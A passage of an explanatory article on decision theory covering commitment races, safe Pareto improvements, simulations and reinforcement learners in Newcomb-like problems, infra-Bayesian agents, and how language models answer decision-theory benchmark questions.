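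This makes FDT's advice look less strange, but it doesn't show that the advice is right. Once someone has made a low offer in the ultimatum game, rejecting it costs the other player money. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a rational player would carry out a threat to reject it.

### When both sides choose a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that their blackmailer responds to the agent's policy. Suppose he decides instead to start his program whatever he predicts. If the agent foresees this and takes it into account, she pays, because refusing would cost her $1,000,000 and paying only $1,000. He therefore gains by ignoring predicted refusals, provided that she predicts him before settling her own policy. Likewise, she gains by refusing whatever she predicts about him, provided that he predicts her before settling his. If both adopt these policies, the program runs, she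 refuses, and each loses $1,000,000.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's rule is fixed, so an FDT agent can draw an arrow from her function to the prediction and work out the best output. When two agents predict each other, each agent's function may depend on the other's, and FDT doesn't specify which way the arrow should point.

The game of Chicken shows what is at stake. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs to the row player are:

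| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |
| Go straight | 3 | −10 |

If the drivers are identical twins, FDT recommends swerving, because both will do the same thing, and each gets 2 if they both swerve and −10 if they both go straight. But if they reason differently, one of them can gain by visibly throwing out her steering wheel. The other driver then gets 1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves and she gets 3. Each driver therefore wants to commit first. If both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

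Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises from this game. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts and not, for example, about whether someone has threatened them unfairly. Such agents are both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect to succeed and give in when resisting would have worse consequences. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control the other.

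An agent moves second if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. An agent who predicts a stubborn opponent and then adapts has therefore moved second, even if the opponent won't exist for another century.

A driver may have reason to commit even without knowing whether the other driver has. Suppose that two uncommitted drivers both swerve, and that an uncommitted driver always gives way to a committed one. If a driver assigns probability *q* to the other having already committed, committing is worth 3 − 13*q* and waiting is worth 2 − *q*, so committing is better when *q* is below 1/12. If both drivers start with *q* below 1/12, both commit and they crash.

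According to Kokotajlo, UDT makes the problem worse, because adopting it is like making many commitments at once. An agent has an incentive to adopt UDT as early as possible, before she learns that others have committed and finds it best to give way. But the earlier she does so, the less she understands the commitments she is making. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is glad that he couldn't bind himself.

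Trying to be fair doesn't remove the danger. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines a fair bargain using the Nash solution and the other using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, but Ben has no use for more than $50. Under the Nash solution, each gets $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33, so each receives two-thirds of the most they could gain. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, their demands total $116.67. Each regards the other as a bully and will resist.

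One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought things through, so they may not yet be that clever when they commit. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that AI systems could bind themselves more easily by changing their own code, and that such threats do sometimes lead to disaster among humans. He thinks commitment races might be a serious problem.

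### Ways out of the race

Perfect prediction might settle what the agents should do. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, studies players who would correctly predict each other whatever they chose, and proposes a way to find the outcome they should reach. Each player works out the highest payoff she can guarantee herself among the outcomes still under consideration. The players then rule out every outcome that gives either of them less than her guaranteed payoff, and repeat until at most one outcome is left.

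In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets at least 1, which rules out the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 2, so mutual defection is ruled out too, and both players cooperate. Unlike the reasoning about twins, this method also applies to games in which the players have different options and payoffs. Fourny proves that a game has at most one such solution, and that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another.

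But some games, such as Chicken, have no solution of this kind. Swerving guarantees a payoff of at least 1, which rules out the crash. A driver who goes straight can then meet only someone who swerves, so going straight guarantees 3. Both drivers can reason this way, but no outcome gives both 3, so the procedure rules out every outcome. The players' knowledge of each other doesn't determine who should give way.

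An agent could instead choose a policy that gives others no reason to be stubborn. Suppose a driver swerves for anyone who is willing to swerve, but goes straight with probability *r* against someone who has committed to going straight. The stubborn driver then expects 3 − 13*r*, which is less than the 2 each driver gets when both swerve if *r* is above 1/13. The first driver can therefore swerve for stubborn drivers about 92% of the time and still leave others with no reason to commit to going straight.

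The same idea limits the damage when agents disagree about fairness. If Ann demands $66.67, Ben can accept with a probability just under 75%. Her expected gain is then slightly below the $50 he thinks is fair, so she gains nothing by asking for more. If she insists anyway, they fail to agree about a quarter of the time, whereas they would always fail if Ben refused every such demand. However, the policy works only if Ann learns of it before she commits and Ben adopts it without first giving in to her. They can therefore still race to commit before the policy has any effect.

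*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its method may stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

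Another proposal is to require a delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each side can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have done. Two drivers who both announced they would go straight could then reconsider. But each would still want the other to withdraw first, so the delay could start a new race. The proposal also requires a way to enforce the delay, which is hard to imagine for agents who predict each other without communicating.

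Safe Pareto improvements aim to reduce the harm done when agents fail to agree. In Levine's description of the idea, which comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer, principals send agents to play a game for them and change the agents' options or incentives so that no principal ends up worse off, however the agents would have played. In Chicken, the drivers' employers can do this without predicting who will swerve. They might replace the cars with remote-controlled models and tell the drivers to behave exactly as they would have in real ones. If both go straight, the employers lose two models instead of two cars.

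*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* applies this approach to programs that read each other's code. Most earlier research on such programs, including the work on FairBot, looked for equilibria in which they cooperate. This paper considers what happens when the players fail to coordinate on an equilibrium, as the two stubborn drivers do. Safe Pareto improvements don't determine who should give way, and they work only if the agents treat the substitute game as seriously as the original. A driver who became more reckless because the cars were only models could leave her employer worse off than before.

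## Simulations and learning agents in predictor problems

FairBot and similar programs follow a rule written for one game. Other researchers have programmed agents that perform FDT's calculation or learn from rewards, and had them play many rounds against predictors and copies. The results depend heavily on what the predictor responds to and how the programmer represents each theory.

### FDT agents in an evolving population

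*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes an early simulation in which FDT agents compete with other types of agent for a share of a population. After each generation of games, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1%, favouring low scorers. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If one agent defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate and agents who always defect. The defectors represent CDT, which recommends defecting in a one-off game. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that correctly identifies her opponent's type 90% of the time.

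FDT agents assume that other FDT agents who receive the same signal will make the same choice. With these payoffs, they cooperate when they receive an FDT signal and defect otherwise. In the first generation, they can expect 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate a simulated population of 10,000.

FDT agents also did well when Topper chose the payoffs at random, but they needed a signal that was right about 65% of the time. At 60% or below, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. When CDT agents outnumbered them about nine to one at the start, FDT agents eventually won, but only because random mutations added to their numbers until cooperating was worthwhile.

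Much of this follows from the set-up. FDT agents do well because they can recognise each other, and agents that always cooperated on seeing an FDT signal would score just as well without using a decision theory. The set-up also prevents other types from imitating the signal. In a population of only FDT agents, the average score is 6.7. A defector that could send the signal just as reliably would average 9.4, and would spread until FDT agents had reason to distrust the signal.

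The FDT agents' average is below 7 because they defect whenever the signal is wrong, even when they know that everyone in the population follows FDT. Topper acknowledges this odd behaviour and suggests that a better model would make agents with the same beliefs act alike.

In the second game, 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The prizes are 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents quickly take over. When Topper randomised the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, FDT agents dominated in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar for one-boxing to earn more, FDT agents also take both boxes, so the two types earn the same.

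Causal decision theorists already accept these averages, which can be calculated without running the program. The dispute is over whether average winnings across full and empty boxes are the right test of rationality, and letting agents reproduce according to those winnings presupposes that they are. So the simulation shows only that a disposition to one-box can spread among agents who face predictors, although Topper hoped that an evolutionary test would "dissolve some philosophical questions" about rationality.

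The result of the third game depends even more on how the program represents CDT. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer she is to two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will make the same guess. They choose 21.05, which is exactly right, while CDT agents choose 23.68.

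CDT agents do worse because the program makes them ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average, a model Topper concedes is "perhaps rather shallow". CDT does not require this. If all the agents, CDT and FDT alike, expected the others to guess 20, 20 would be the right guess, and a CDT agent could choose it without believing her guess affected anyone else's.

### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learner doesn't need to start with a decision theory. It tries different acts and comes to favour those that have brought high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their environments, rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its act. A policy can assign probabilities to acts, for example a 90%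 chance of taking one box.

Their first example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. This trial might show that careful driving works better. But if the car then drives carefully every day and other drivers know it, they may start cutting in front of it. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

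The same thing happens in their version of Newcomb's problem. The open box holds 5. The closed box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box, and is otherwise empty.

| How often the learner takes one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both boxes | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
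| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. A learner that tries both acts will discover this and take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often, but the difference of 5 remains. If the learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can only settle on always taking both boxes. This earns it 5, whereas always taking one box would have earned it 10.

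Bell and colleagues generalize this result by proving that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is the best one available to an agent with that policy. The proof requires the learner to keep exploring, because a learner that stopped could take one box forever without finding out what both boxes pay.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to CDT's advice. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With the same prizes and 99% accuracy, taking one box would then average 9.9 and taking both would average 5.1, so an ordinary learner would come to prefer one box. This would explain an earlier finding in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier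 and Shen, 2016) that unmodified learning algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility solution" to Newcomb's problem. That phrase commonly describes one-boxing.

In other problems, some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose Death chooses between Damascus and Aleppo with the same probabilities as the learner, and avoiding him is worth 10. The best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to each city half the time. A learner that always chooses the act with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random trials, can't follow this policy, so it never settles.

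A softmax learner can settle on a policy that randomizes between acts, because it gives each act a probability that increases with the act's estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three acts in which even a softmax learner will almost surely never settle on a policy.

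A learner can also settle on a poor policy when it plays with a copy of itself. Suppose both get 2 if they choose A, both get 1 if they choose B, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. If they always choose B, a learner that tries A gets nothing because its copy still chooses B, so it may keep choosing B. An FDT agent who knew she was playing with a copy would choose A.

These results apply to learners that estimate the value of individual acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and usually settle on the one with the highest average reward. In their Newcomb example, such a learner would compare the figures in the last column of the table and always take one box.

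### Infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. A Bayesian agent gives every possible environment a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also treat several environments as possible without assigning them probabilities. It then judges a policy by how well that policy would do in the worst of these environments.

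Their agent makes each choice as follows:

1. It starts with a list of candidate policies, including some that randomise.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward in every environment it considers possible. These environments may depend on the policy, for example because a predictor reads it.
3. It scores the policy by the lowest of these expected rewards.
4. It selects the policy with the highest score and uses that policy to choose an act.

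When the agent observes something, it removes the possibilities that the observation rules out but records the rewards it would have expected in them. It does this to keep its later judgements of policies consistent with its earlier ones, which is also an aim of UDT.

In the test on Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box may hold $10. Let *p* be the agent's probability of taking one box and *α* the predictor's accuracy. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p* × (2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*), so the policy's expected reward is

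10 × [*p* × (2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*).

The expected payoff increases with *p*, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy *α* is above 0.55, and decreases with *p* when *α* is below 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when *α* was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

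The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one environment to consider, so its worst-case score was an ordinary expected value. It took one box because it compared policies, as a UDT agent would. Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent one-boxes "for the correct reason" and that EDT does not, but this test can't support that claim because an EDT agent would also take one box.

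They also report, without giving figures, that the approach finds the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the game with a copy. Ordinary learners can fail in some of these problems, but they have to discover the rewards from experience.

The worst-case rule matters in a different experiment, which has no predictor. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine occasionally costs the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's regret, which is how far its expected total falls short of what the best policy would earn with full knowledge of the world. The results for agents that always chose the machine with the highest estimated value were:

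| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% to be risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% to be risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% to be risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian who badly underestimates the danger, but no better than one with accurate beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution hurts its performance. Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and it can't yet plan over several steps.

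### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models in 2024. The current version, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test how well a model reasons about such problems. The other 130 measure its attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

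*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, gets 98% of the skill questions right. Random guessing would get 40%. The score doesn't show which theory the model prefers, just as a student can work out what CDT recommends without accepting it.

The 2024 study found that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were also more likely to one-box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026). This isn't strong evidence that one-boxing is correct, because more capable models might have learned more from writers who favour it, or training might have rewarded answers that sound cooperative.

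DTBench mostly cannot distinguish EDT from FDT, because its questions concern accurate predictions of a model's behaviour and interactions with copies or near-copies, where the two theories usually agree. Epoch AI records how often a model's attitudes match EDT's advice, but a high figure could equally indicate a preference for FDT. Problems such as the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail would separate the two theories better.

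*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test, in early 2026, of seven models from different companies. (A "thirder" answers one-third in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability.) All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, six chose to smoke, one of them with little confidence, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. One-boxing and smoking matches FDT's advice but not that of a simple version of EDT, which advises against smoking.

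The post also asked what the models would do if the closed box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The post suggests that models that switch aren't one-boxing on principle, but EDT and FDT also recommend switching unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box yields $990.99 on average and taking both yields $1,010.01. Grok calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek but still took one box, which neither theory recommends at 99% accuracy.

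The post acknowledges that the sample was small and that asking for a "personal" answer may have influenced the results. The models also answered the smoking question in the same conversation as the earlier questions. Since the smoking lesion is a standard example, a model might choose to smoke because it has seen that answer many times, without applying FDT or any other theory.
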